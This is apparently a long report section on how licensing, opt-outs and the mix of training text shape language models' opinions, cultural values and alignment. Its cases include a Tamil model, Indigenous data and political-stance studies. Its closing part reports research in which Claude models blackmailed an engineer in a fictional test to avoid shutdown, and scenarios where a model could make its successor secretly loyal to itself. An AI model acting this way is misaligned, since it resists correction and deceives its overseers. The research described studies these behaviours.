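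### How little text there is

Refusing to license a dataset can matter a great deal in a language with little data, even if a similar refusal would hardly matter in English. IsiXhosa has roughly 8 million native speakers, but Rajab and colleagues found only about 61 hours of publicly available speech in the language, so their ten-hour dataset was a noticeable addition.

Far more people speak Tamil than isiXhosa, and its oldest surviving poems date back about two millennia, but much of the Tamil text in public datasets is duplicated. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a model trained mostly on Tamil. The team first estimated that they had about 45 billion tokens by native writers. Because most public Tamil datasets come from the same few web crawls, 16 to 19 billion tokens were left after the team removed near-duplicates.

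Olmo 3's developers had 9 trillion tokens to choose from, mostly in English. An archive of 100 million tokens would be about 0.001% of that collection but 0.6% of the supply of Tamil text, so its owner's licensing decision would affect the Tamil supply more than 500 times as much, as a share of the total.

The effect is even larger for some kinds of writing. The team's first collection contained only 480 million tokens of modern literary books, 190 million of everyday dialogue and 57 million of classical and cultural text. A publisher with 100 million tokens of modern novels could therefore withdraw about a fifth of the modern literary text.

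Decisions about web crawling matter even more. About 98% of that first collection came from Common Crawl, so a hosting company popular with Tamil writers could remove much of it by changing a default setting, as Shoptet did for Czech shops.

### Agaram and the terms attached to its sources

Kumaresan and colleagues, a team of three, released the model Agaram in October 2026. They spent about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services on it and a smaller model they had built first, a budget that left little room for buying licences. They trained Agaram, which has 2.5 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil, with many sources repeated.

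The team at first reviewed how each dataset's publisher had produced it. For the final model, it instead accepted any openly licensed dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, regardless of how the publisher had obtained the text. This rule excluded much of what the team had collected itself, including blogs, scanned books and the classical works that volunteers at Project Madurai have typed up since 1998. The team later accepted the readable part, about 0.9 billion tokens.

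This rule is practical, but it is a poor guide to whether people consented. A Tamil blogger's posts would fail if the team had copied them directly, but pass if someone else had scraped them into a dataset and given it an open licence, even though nobody would have asked the blogger in either case. An Esethu dataset would fail because its public licence forbids commercial use, even though the speakers agreed to take part and were paid.

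The developers then audited the terms attached to their sources and found three conflicts with their plan to let anyone use the model, including for business:

- A set of Tamil example answers carried a licence that allows commercial use, but it was a translation of Stanford University's Alpaca data, which is for non-commercial use only.
- The licence for one program that the team used to turn scanned pages into text treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative of the program.
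- Sarvam AI, whose service re-read 358 damaged library books for the team, forbids customers to train AI models on the results without written permission.

Text from the two scanning tools made up 0.27% of the main stage of pretraining and 0.89% of the final stage, or about 175 million tokens in all. The team asked both providers for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October. It released the model anyway, with a notice naming the material, and is seeking legal advice. On Alpaca, the team argues that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data. Kumaresan and colleagues acknowledge that the law on this is unsettled, and that the argument doesn't address the scanning tools' terms, which are conditions for using a product.

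Kumaresan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this, since few developers disclose as much. But all three restrictions came from a university or a software maker, and none from a Tamil author. People who write contracts can attach conditions to old Tamil books that the books' writers and readers never set.

Building Agaram mainly on Tamil did not make its values entirely local. Google's Gemma wrote most of the AI-generated replies that the team used in post-training, so some of Agaram's manner and judgement probably comes from Google. When asked who leads the government of Tamil Nadu, Agaram named a person and added, without prompting, that the government was doing well, an opinion whose source nobody has traced.

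Agaram translated between Tamil and English better than a small version of Gemma did, but it was weak on facts. An AI judge found its replies usable on 25 of 50 everyday prompts, compared with 34 for that version of Gemma after the team trained it on their own example conversations. A community that builds its own model may therefore find that people still prefer an adapted general model.

### Publishing openly or holding back

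A community that publishes its archive openly lets developers learn from its own words, but it cannot take the copies back. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist quoted in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), warns that the value will go to companies that "don't care about us". Tarkowski adds that a company with more computing power can combine open data with its other sources and release a product first, leaving no market for a local developer. The community may end up paying for a product it helped to create.

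Open data also helps local developers. Agaram could hardly exist without it, because its team of three would struggle to negotiate a different kind of benefit with every dataset's owner.

When a community withholds its texts, general models can still generate text about it. In National Indigenous Times' *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, a Māori leader named Mikaere says large models already answer questions in te reo Māori and about the Māori world, not always correctly. These models are trained on whatever else is online. For small languages, that includes pages that well-meaning people machine-translated but could not check, according to Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026).

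Suppose developers can find 100 million tokens about a community, and its members wrote 30 million of them. If the members withdraw 20 million, developers lose a fifth of the text about the community and two-thirds of what its members wrote. The members' share of the text falls from 30% to 12.5%, and outsiders wrote the rest.

Open release doesn't guarantee much influence either, since developers may filter out the text or larger sources may outweigh it. A community that releases its text openly gives up control of it without being sure of gaining representation.

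In some cases, a restrictive licence leads people to release data they would otherwise have kept private. Volunteers in Namibia made more than 5,000 translated sentences in Oshindonga and were willing to share them on acceptable terms. Rajab and colleagues report that the volunteers could not release the sentences because they lacked an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them.

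### Absence by choice

A language can be missing from a corpus because nobody asked its speakers (*exclusion*) or because they said no (*refusal*). The corpus looks the same in both cases, and tests of the resulting model would give the same results. A developer can remedy exclusion by asking and paying, but collecting the text after a refusal would be a new wrong.

Exclusion is much more common than refusal, because AI companies buy mostly from large publishers and few small communities have ever received an offer. People's data can also end up in a model against their wishes when nobody asks them. Mikaere told RNZ, in *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, that people had provided data without really giving permission to use it for AI.

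Supporters of refusal can argue that a community's absence is not a failure of representation if the community chose it. Representation matters because leaving people out treats their views as worth less than other people's, and a community that declined a fair offer has not been treated that way. Insisting on its text for the sake of balance would repeat an old pattern in which outsiders decide that a people's knowledge is too useful to leave with them.

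This argument seems right about what a developer owes the community, provided the offer was fair. A choice between giving everything away and being left out is a poor test of what people want, as the Oshindonga case shows. But even when a community has good reasons to withhold its text, doing so leaves the model less accurate, which can harm the community's own members. The community can't stop a chatbot from answering questions about it, so a Māori teenager who asks about a funeral custom may get a confident answer that came from tourist websites.

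It is also hard to say who can refuse on behalf of a whole people. Te Hiku's five tribes can decide about their own recordings, but te reo Māori also belongs to many other tribes. Some 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North and may want different things from an AI model than the elders at home. Māori specialists also differ over the right licence terms. Building on Te Hiku's licence, Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five alternatives to reflect traditional law on ownership, guardianship and social rank.

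The African datasets raise the same difficulty. The people who helped to make the Dholuo recordings chose their licence, but they can't have consulted five million speakers. Okorie says that organisations funding African datasets typically require creators to give up all their rights, so the funder, not the community, decides whether the data is open. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) examined 249 African language projects and found that many lacked licensing documents, so some creators may never have chosen a licence.

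Where members disagree, a community has reason to withhold its archive at first, because it cannot take the archive back once developers have copied it. Te Hiku calls its licence a living one and expects to change it. But *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that communities which withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may keep it from their own people and stop it passing to the next generation.

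## How the mix of training text affects the opinions a model expresses

Refusals, prices and licences can affect the values in a model's answers only if those answers depend on the mix of text the model was trained on. Experiments show that the mix can affect the answers. It is much less clear how much the mix has to change before the answers change, and how much of the effect remains after post-training.

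### Measuring a model's opinions

Researchers give models questionnaires such as the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that scores people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from liberal to conservative. Feng, Park and colleagues used it in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023).

A single answer is weak evidence of a model's opinion, because the model may reply differently when a question is reworded or even repeated exactly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about each of 239 statements more than two thousand times. The statements, including one about free childcare for at least three days a week, came from online quizzes that help voters in seven European countries find the party closest to them. The researchers used six versions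 of each statement, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, combined them with 12 instructions, and collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations.

The reversed versions detect a model that simply tends to agree. If it supports both free childcare and the opposite, the two answers cancel out. Each policy issue gets a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). A score near zero can mean that the model takes no position or that its answers are inconsistent.

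The opinions a model expresses also depend on the type of question and the language it is asked in. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct survey questions often draw neutral or cautious answers, so its researchers instead gave models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that answers in English were the most left-wing and libertarian.

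The effects of pretraining should be easiest to see in base models, but these models are the hardest to survey because many of their replies are unusable.

### Political text in six training datasets

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of three open models with those in their training text. They randomly sampled English documents from six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column shows how closely the stances in each dataset matched those of the model trained on it.

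| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
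| Example answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Every dataset contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. On average, 5.4% of documents in the four earlier-stage datasets take a political side, compared with 2.5% in the two post-training datasets. Among the documents that take a side, the imbalance is greater in the post-training datasets.

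The labels are imperfect. In a test on web documents, the labelling models identified 89% of the right-leaning ones but only 81% of the left-leaning, so the true imbalance could be larger. Mislabelled neutral documents could matter more, because about 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral. If the models labelled 1% of those as political, the errors would make up more than a sixth of all documents labelled political.

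To check their main finding without reading the documents, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This supports the main finding less than it seems to, because the researchers used a list of 94 popular American news sites and classed 74 of them as left-leaning. A corpus that took the same number of documents from every site on the list would get 79% of them from left-leaning outlets. The actual figure for Dolma 3 was 85%.

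A left-leaning corpus may still be representative of the public. The labelling instructions defined left and right by the language and positions of the two main American parties, so a document supporting climate action counts as left-leaning even in a country where nearly every party wants it. Ceron and colleagues state that they are not arguing for the two sides to be equal.

#### From the data to the models

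To compare text with models, the researchers had another language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They scored each dataset on each policy like this:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. Free-market policies scored −0.49 and limits on migration −0.09. The models' stances followed a similar pattern, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Most of the base models already showed this pattern. Pythia's correlation was the weakest and could be due to chance, probably because many of its answers were unusable.

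That is a strong correlation, but each calculation uses only eight points, one for each policy. Correlation also does not measure whether the stances match in strength, so a model whose views were all twice as strong as those in its data could still correlate perfectly with them.

A more serious difficulty is that the pretraining datasets hardly differ in their stances, which correlate at 0.96 on average. The correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997, so Falcon's opinions would match the Pile about as well as they match its own training text, RefinedWeb. The study shows that models and English web text lean the same way, but it can't show that changing a model's training text would change its opinions. Testing that would require models whose training text leans in different directions.

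The pretraining text for Olmo's previous version had about 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 for Olmo 3, yet Ceron and colleagues found very similar patterns in both generations. If those counts can be compared, this is weak evidence that a noticeable change in the mix made little difference to the models' opinions.

### How post-training sets a model's stances

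*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracks when models' stances change during post-training. The models gave free-form answers to 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Post-training usually has two main parts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as preferred.

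Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a language model. In a small Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

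These changes reflect the stances in the training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, whereas 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers supported whatever the question was about. These datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and the stances were a side effect.

Preference optimisation changed the opinions models expressed much less when it used two standard datasets. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mostly in length, tone or style, and express nearly the same values. The researchers describe the resulting changes as minimal, but one method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely.

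The researchers also built 9,453 pairs of answers in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with one common method raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, while another method, which penalises departures from the earlier model, had almost no effect. Preference optimisation can therefore shift a model's values if the paired answers express different values and the method allows the shift.

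Google DeepMind found something similar for safety rather than politics. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two did about equally well on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models.

### Do the two findings conflict?

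Ceron and colleagues conclude that a model's stances already match its data during pretraining, whereas Bhatia and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the dominant influence. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Ceron's scores mainly measure which side a model takes, while the biggest change in Bhatia's experiments was in how often a model took a side. A model could keep its leanings from pretraining but learn to express them less often when fine-tuned on WildChat.

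The studies also tested different things. Olmo 3's post-training text leans the same way as its pretraining text on all eight policies, so its answers can't show which would have more influence if the two leaned in different directions. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left out pretraining and compared only the effects of later training on a given base model. But their result does rule out the strongest reading of Ceron's, that pretraining alone settles a model's expressed values, because the same base model ended up with different stances depending on which examples it imitated.

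For preference optimisation, the mathematics shows how the two stages combine. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the result of fully optimised training. For two possible answers, it implies:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(*β* × *g*)

Here *g* is the first answer's reward minus the second's, and *β* is how strongly the training favors higher-reward answers. Suppose a change in the corpus raises a base model's probability of giving a certain opinion from 50% to 60%. The table shows how much of that change would remain after this training.

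| *β* × *g* | Result if the base model starts at 50% | Result if it starts at 60% | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

If the reward favours neither opinion, the effect of the corpus remains in full. If the reward strongly favours one, the model almost always gives that opinion and the effect of the corpus disappears. Licensing is therefore most likely to affect opinions that the developer did not think about or deliberately left alone. On abortion or immigration, where developers take care to make models sound balanced, a modest change in the corpus might have no visible effect.

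The same formula explains how a small group of people can have a large influence. If slightly more than half of the people judging answers prefer one view, that view may earn only slightly more reward, but a large *β* can make the model express it almost every time.

Post-training may remove a political leaning or only keep it out of the answers. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal activity of a base model and its post-trained version in partisan directions while each completed 12 political prompts. The base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained version's stayed balanced. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the partisan structure remains under a neutral surface. They point to an internal shift that was the same in both models, but this is poor evidence because their method of calculating the shift made it the same. The difference in the text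 is more informative, and suggests that post-training can stop a leaning from affecting what a model writes.

### Experiments that change only the text

The best way to test whether training text changes a model's opinions is to train copies of the same model on different text. Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They continued pretraining separate copies of each on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right, with hateful posts removed.

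The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text. Text from left-wing Reddit forums caused the largest change, moving RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most changes were small. On average, news moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points and Reddit by 1.60, even though all of the added text in most versions came from one political side. Withdrawing some outlets from a large mixed corpus would change the training text far less than these one-sided additions did.

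RoBERTa models with different leanings also differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups, though they were about equally good at detecting it overall. Feng and colleagues also noticed that models trained more on books were more socially conservative than those trained mainly on web pages. They suggest that older books may be the reason, though those models differed in other ways too.

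#### Chinese state media

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect on a narrower subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news that the Chinese government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media on similar events
- a random selection of Chinese web pages

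Each version then had the same ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

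This is the clearest evidence that the choice of pretraining text can change the political views in a model's answers, and that ordinary post-training doesn't always remove the effect. The change may be a different size in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so each article probably had more influence, and the articles came at the end of pretraining rather than mixed in with everything else. Results with Llama 3.1 were similar, though.

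They also found that such text is common in the data developers use. In a large open dataset made from Common Crawl, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so blocking official sources would not remove most of this text.

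The need for permission affects this result because, as Waight and colleagues point out, publishers of high-quality text are making it harder to get while governments give theirs away. If state-coordinated text makes up 24% of the documents on a subject and half of the other documents become unavailable, the state-coordinated share rises to 39% under the selection formula, even if the government publishes nothing more.

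Commercial models show the pattern this would produce. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. Questions about other subjects showed no clear difference. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in that language if the press was less free. These comparisons don't prove that state media caused the difference, because people in those countries may also write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training data to 114 languages, which should help researchers test this more widely.

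#### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia owned by Elon Musk's xAI. It then measured how often the models came to agree with a user in a debate.

The smaller model trained on Wikipedia adopted left-wing users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions. When trained on Grokipedia, it adopted right-wing users' positions 1.2 points more often. In a model four times as large, switching from Wikipedia to Grokipedia reduced the gap from 8.6 points to almost nothing. These gaps measure which users' positions a model adopts, rather than its own opinions. But two reference works that cover many of the same facts had clearly different effects, so a developer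 who replaces a source because of its licence may change more than the model's knowledge.

The experiments suggest that a model's opinions on a subject depend on how much of the text about that subject changes, rather than how much of the whole corpus changes. Removing a few newspapers from English web text leaves plenty of other writing about abortion, but if a small country's independent press were removed, a model might have little about that country except its government's account.

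### Which cultures a model can speak for

The origin of models' cultural values is similarly uncertain. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of five GPT models with international surveys, which found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The paper gives post-training a decisive role, although the mostly English training text is the more obvious explanation. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that the causes are hard to separate because a company's location affects the text it collects, the languages it supports and the rules it applies to answers.

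Post-training can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses even if nobody withdraws any text. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer survey questions as particular people from 12 countries. A score of 1 meant that the models' answers were as varied as those of real people. A Llama base model scored 1.22 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.59 after it, while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

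Some of the base model's variety was probably error, since it predicted people's answers correctly only about half the time. But its distribution of answers was the closest to the real one of any model tested, so fine-tuning seems to have removed genuine variety too. A version that Ziaei trained further on survey answers was the most accurate, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the real spread of opinion there, compared with 70% to 87% for rich Western countries.

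Dierking and colleagues tested whether models can still take a view that their training did not favour. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that expressed opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. Models trained towards one side chose it on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. With more training, the models also got worse at answering from the other side when told to.

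The models mostly failed because they could no longer tell which answer fitted the view they were supposed to take, not because they refused. Extra training on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability without changing the models' default opinions much. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so commercial models may lose less. But it shows that a community can have plenty of text in the corpus and still be poorly represented in a model's answers, and that a developer might fix this without buying more text.

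### Which way opt-outs would push

The training corpora already collected seem to contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. Right-leaning news outlets block AI crawlers least, so if developers obeyed the blocks, the corpora would shift to the right from their left-leaning starting point.

The amount depends on who classifies the outlets. Ceron and colleagues classified every outlet on their list as left-leaning or right-leaning, with no neutral category. Media Bias/Fact Check would probably call many of their left-leaning outlets neutral, and the outlets it calls neutral block crawlers most often. The table applies Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's blocking rates to the figures for Dolma 3, treating Ceron and colleagues' left-leaning outlets either as left-leaning or as neutral.

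| Blocking rates used | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one, in news | The same, in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 1.77 |
| By outlet rating, treated as left-leaning | 4.6 | 1.68 |
| By outlet rating, treated as neutral | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| By audience, treated as left-leaning | 5.4 | 1.74 |
| By audience, treated as balanced | 4.8 | 1.69 |

In every case the corpus moves to the right but still leans left. The calculation covers only the 94 outlets and assumes that each document shares its outlet's leaning and, again, that refusing outlets are of average size. Some refusals may already have affected the web crawls behind Dolma 3, in which case less of the shift is still to come.

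The ratio would move closer to one mainly because the corpus would lose mainstream reporting, without gaining any conservative writing, so the change may not be an improvement. The corpus would have fewer articles in which journalists report what both sides say, and a larger share of its political text would come from campaigners and commentators.

Changing the mix of training text would probably have only a small effect on a model's general political leaning, because even entirely one-sided news shifted the models in Feng's experiments only slightly. Post-training could easily hide that effect, since the example answers used to post-train Olmo 3 contain more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. But nobody has tested this directly.

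### Who writes the text used in post-training

Paid writers, users and other models supply most post-training text, so copyright in web pages matters less there than in pretraining. *Discit ergo est* (Mahari and Longpre, 2024) describes an audit of 1,800 datasets made for this kind of training. Universities and other academic institutions had created 69% of them, and industrial research labs and companies had each created 11%. Language models had helped produce 12% of the datasets, a share that is surely higher now.

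Such datasets often start with other people's writing. One widely used set has more than 100,000 questions and answers based on 536 Wikipedia articles. In another, specialists in 32 fields wrote questions, language models answered them, and the specialists rated the answers. Text from a few sources can therefore have far more influence than it would as a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

Mahari and Longpre argue that developers who copy these datasets without permission have a weaker fair use defence than those who copy web pages. Unlike blog posts, training examples are written to train AI, so a developer who copies them is using them for their original purpose. There is also a market for them. ROSS lost to a similar argument over Westlaw's headnotes. The datasets are also easier to license, because there are relatively few of them and their makers are usually easy to find. In the audit,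 23% had licences that allowed only research or other non-commercial use.

Values can pass from one model to another through these examples. Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decisions about how ChatGPT should handle politics also influenced other developers' models, even though those developers may have only wanted to teach their models to hold a conversation.

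Removing an unwanted trait from such text is hard. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting example answers that visibly show a trait often works surprisingly poorly. It examined traits including negative emotion and confusion about dates. Political opinions may behave differently, but a developer can't assume that deleting openly political answers will remove another model's politics.

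### Terms that forbid training on a model's answers

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop a competing one. These terms act as another licensing rule, in which an AI company, instead of an author or publisher, gives permission. The terms are contractual, so they could still apply if courts decided that training is fair use or that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers.

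Mahari and Longpre think the terms are probably enforceable against a developer that generates training text directly from another company's model. It is less clear whether they bind a developer that downloads a dataset someone else made. In the case of WildChat, the people who talked to ChatGPT had accepted OpenAI's terms, but a developer who later trains on their conversations may never have accepted them.

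The choice of licence could directly affect a model's opinions. For example, a company might use WildChat instead of Alpaca because Alpaca's licence forbids commercial use. In Bhatia's experiments, that substitution produced a model that mostly stayed neutral instead of one that usually supported the position in question. This happened even though the pretraining text was the same and no community had withdrawn its writing.

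A wealthy company can avoid these restrictions by paying people to write its examples or by using its own earlier models. A small developer is more likely to choose a model whose terms let anyone train on its answers, as the developers of the Tamil model Agaram did with Google's Gemma. The few capable models with permissive terms could therefore strongly influence the values of other developers' models, because their answers, like Enron's emails, are easy to get and safe to use.

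## Whether a narrower range of text makes alignment less robust

Post-training teaches a model how to behave in situations that its developers thought of. Its alignment is *robust* if it also behaves well in situations, and with users, that they did not anticipate. Opinion surveys are a poor test of robustness because most of their questions resemble the conversations in post-training.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether licensing or opt-outs make alignment less robust. Kandpal and colleagues tested Comma, their model trained on open text, for knowledge, reasoning and programming, and Fan and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained without websites that had opted out. The best evidence therefore comes from researchers who changed a model's training text for other reasons.

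Some evidence suggests that pretraining text matters most in situations that post-training covers poorly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in this test the model worked on its own and could send emails. The paper concluded that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Claude apparently treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

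If they are right, a narrower corpus could leave a model with less to rely on. It might contain fewer examples of moral reasoning, too little hostile text for the model to recognise hostility, or too little about some users for the model to represent them.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text can affect alignment after post-training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied the text about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove documents about AI and menacing non-human characters, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. They trained others on the ordinary text plus AI-written articles, papers and film summaries in which an AI faced a tempting choice and behaved either well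 or badly. These additions made up about 1% of the tokens.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. All the models had the same post-training, on more than two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often they chose the bad option in the 2,671 scenarios that the added documents were based on. The last column shows the results when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

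| What the model read about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| The same, in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| The same, in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |

Training on text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices, measured after post-training, from 34% to 9%. The rate also fell from 31% to 7% on the other 1,503 scenarios, for which the researchers wrote no documents, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

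More strangely, spreading text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining and midtraining left the finished model better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, while adding it only in midtraining left the model worse behaved. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour early may be easier to correct later. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on such text throughout also improved sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and while its training data still included text about misbehaving AI.

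These models only chose between two written options, and the researchers trained each version only once. The added text was also far more targeted than anything a licence would add or remove, with about 2,800 documents for every scenario. Still, the experiment shows that text making up 1% of the tokens can affect behaviour, and that training on two million example conversations does not fully undo the effect.

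### How long a lesson from documents lasts

A smaller experiment showed that such effects can fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which made other training less likely to confuse the results. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 AI-written documents, many of which described AI systems that naturally came to care about animals. They trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

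Both copies then went through ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't mean the model forgot the documents entirely, since the second copy had also learned about compassion, in a different way. But a fall from 77% to 48% after 2,500 examples is steep, especially as commercial post-training uses far more examples. The effect in Tice's experiment survived much longer training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they taught compassion to a model that had already been post-trained. Tice's models were also trained on about a thousand times as much relevant text.

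The 77% is probably less impressive than it looks. The copy trained on documents saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the other one. A version of Google's Gemini also wrote the documents and graded the answers. Models trained on documents that Claude and Grok models wrote from the same template scored eight or nine points lower than those trained on Gemini's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this to mean that Gemini wrote better training data, but the grader may have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

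Losing text to licensing refusals would affect all of pretraining, so it resembles Tice's experiment more than this one, and any effect might last. But the lost text would be spread over thousands of subjects, so the effect on any one of them would be much weaker.

### Losing fiction and journalism

Novels, advice columns and editorials show people deciding what to do and explaining why. Much of this writing belongs to publishers, who can refuse to license it to AI companies or charge them for it. If models learn moral reasoning from this writing, those trained without it could end up with rules but little ability to apply them to new problems.

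Anthropic's experiments support part of this argument. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

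They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different data. In these conversations, a user faced a moral dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on imitations of the test. Learning why an action was right seems to have helped more than seeing the right action many times.

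Stories helped too. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fiction about admirable AI characters. The stories described what the characters thought and felt, and how they set boundaries and handled criticism. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a training program rewards good results.

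But an AI model wrote all of these stories, so Anthropic didn't need a novelist's permission. That model had presumably learned how stories work from human fiction, but developers already have models that can write stories, and a publisher that refuses to license its books now can't change that.

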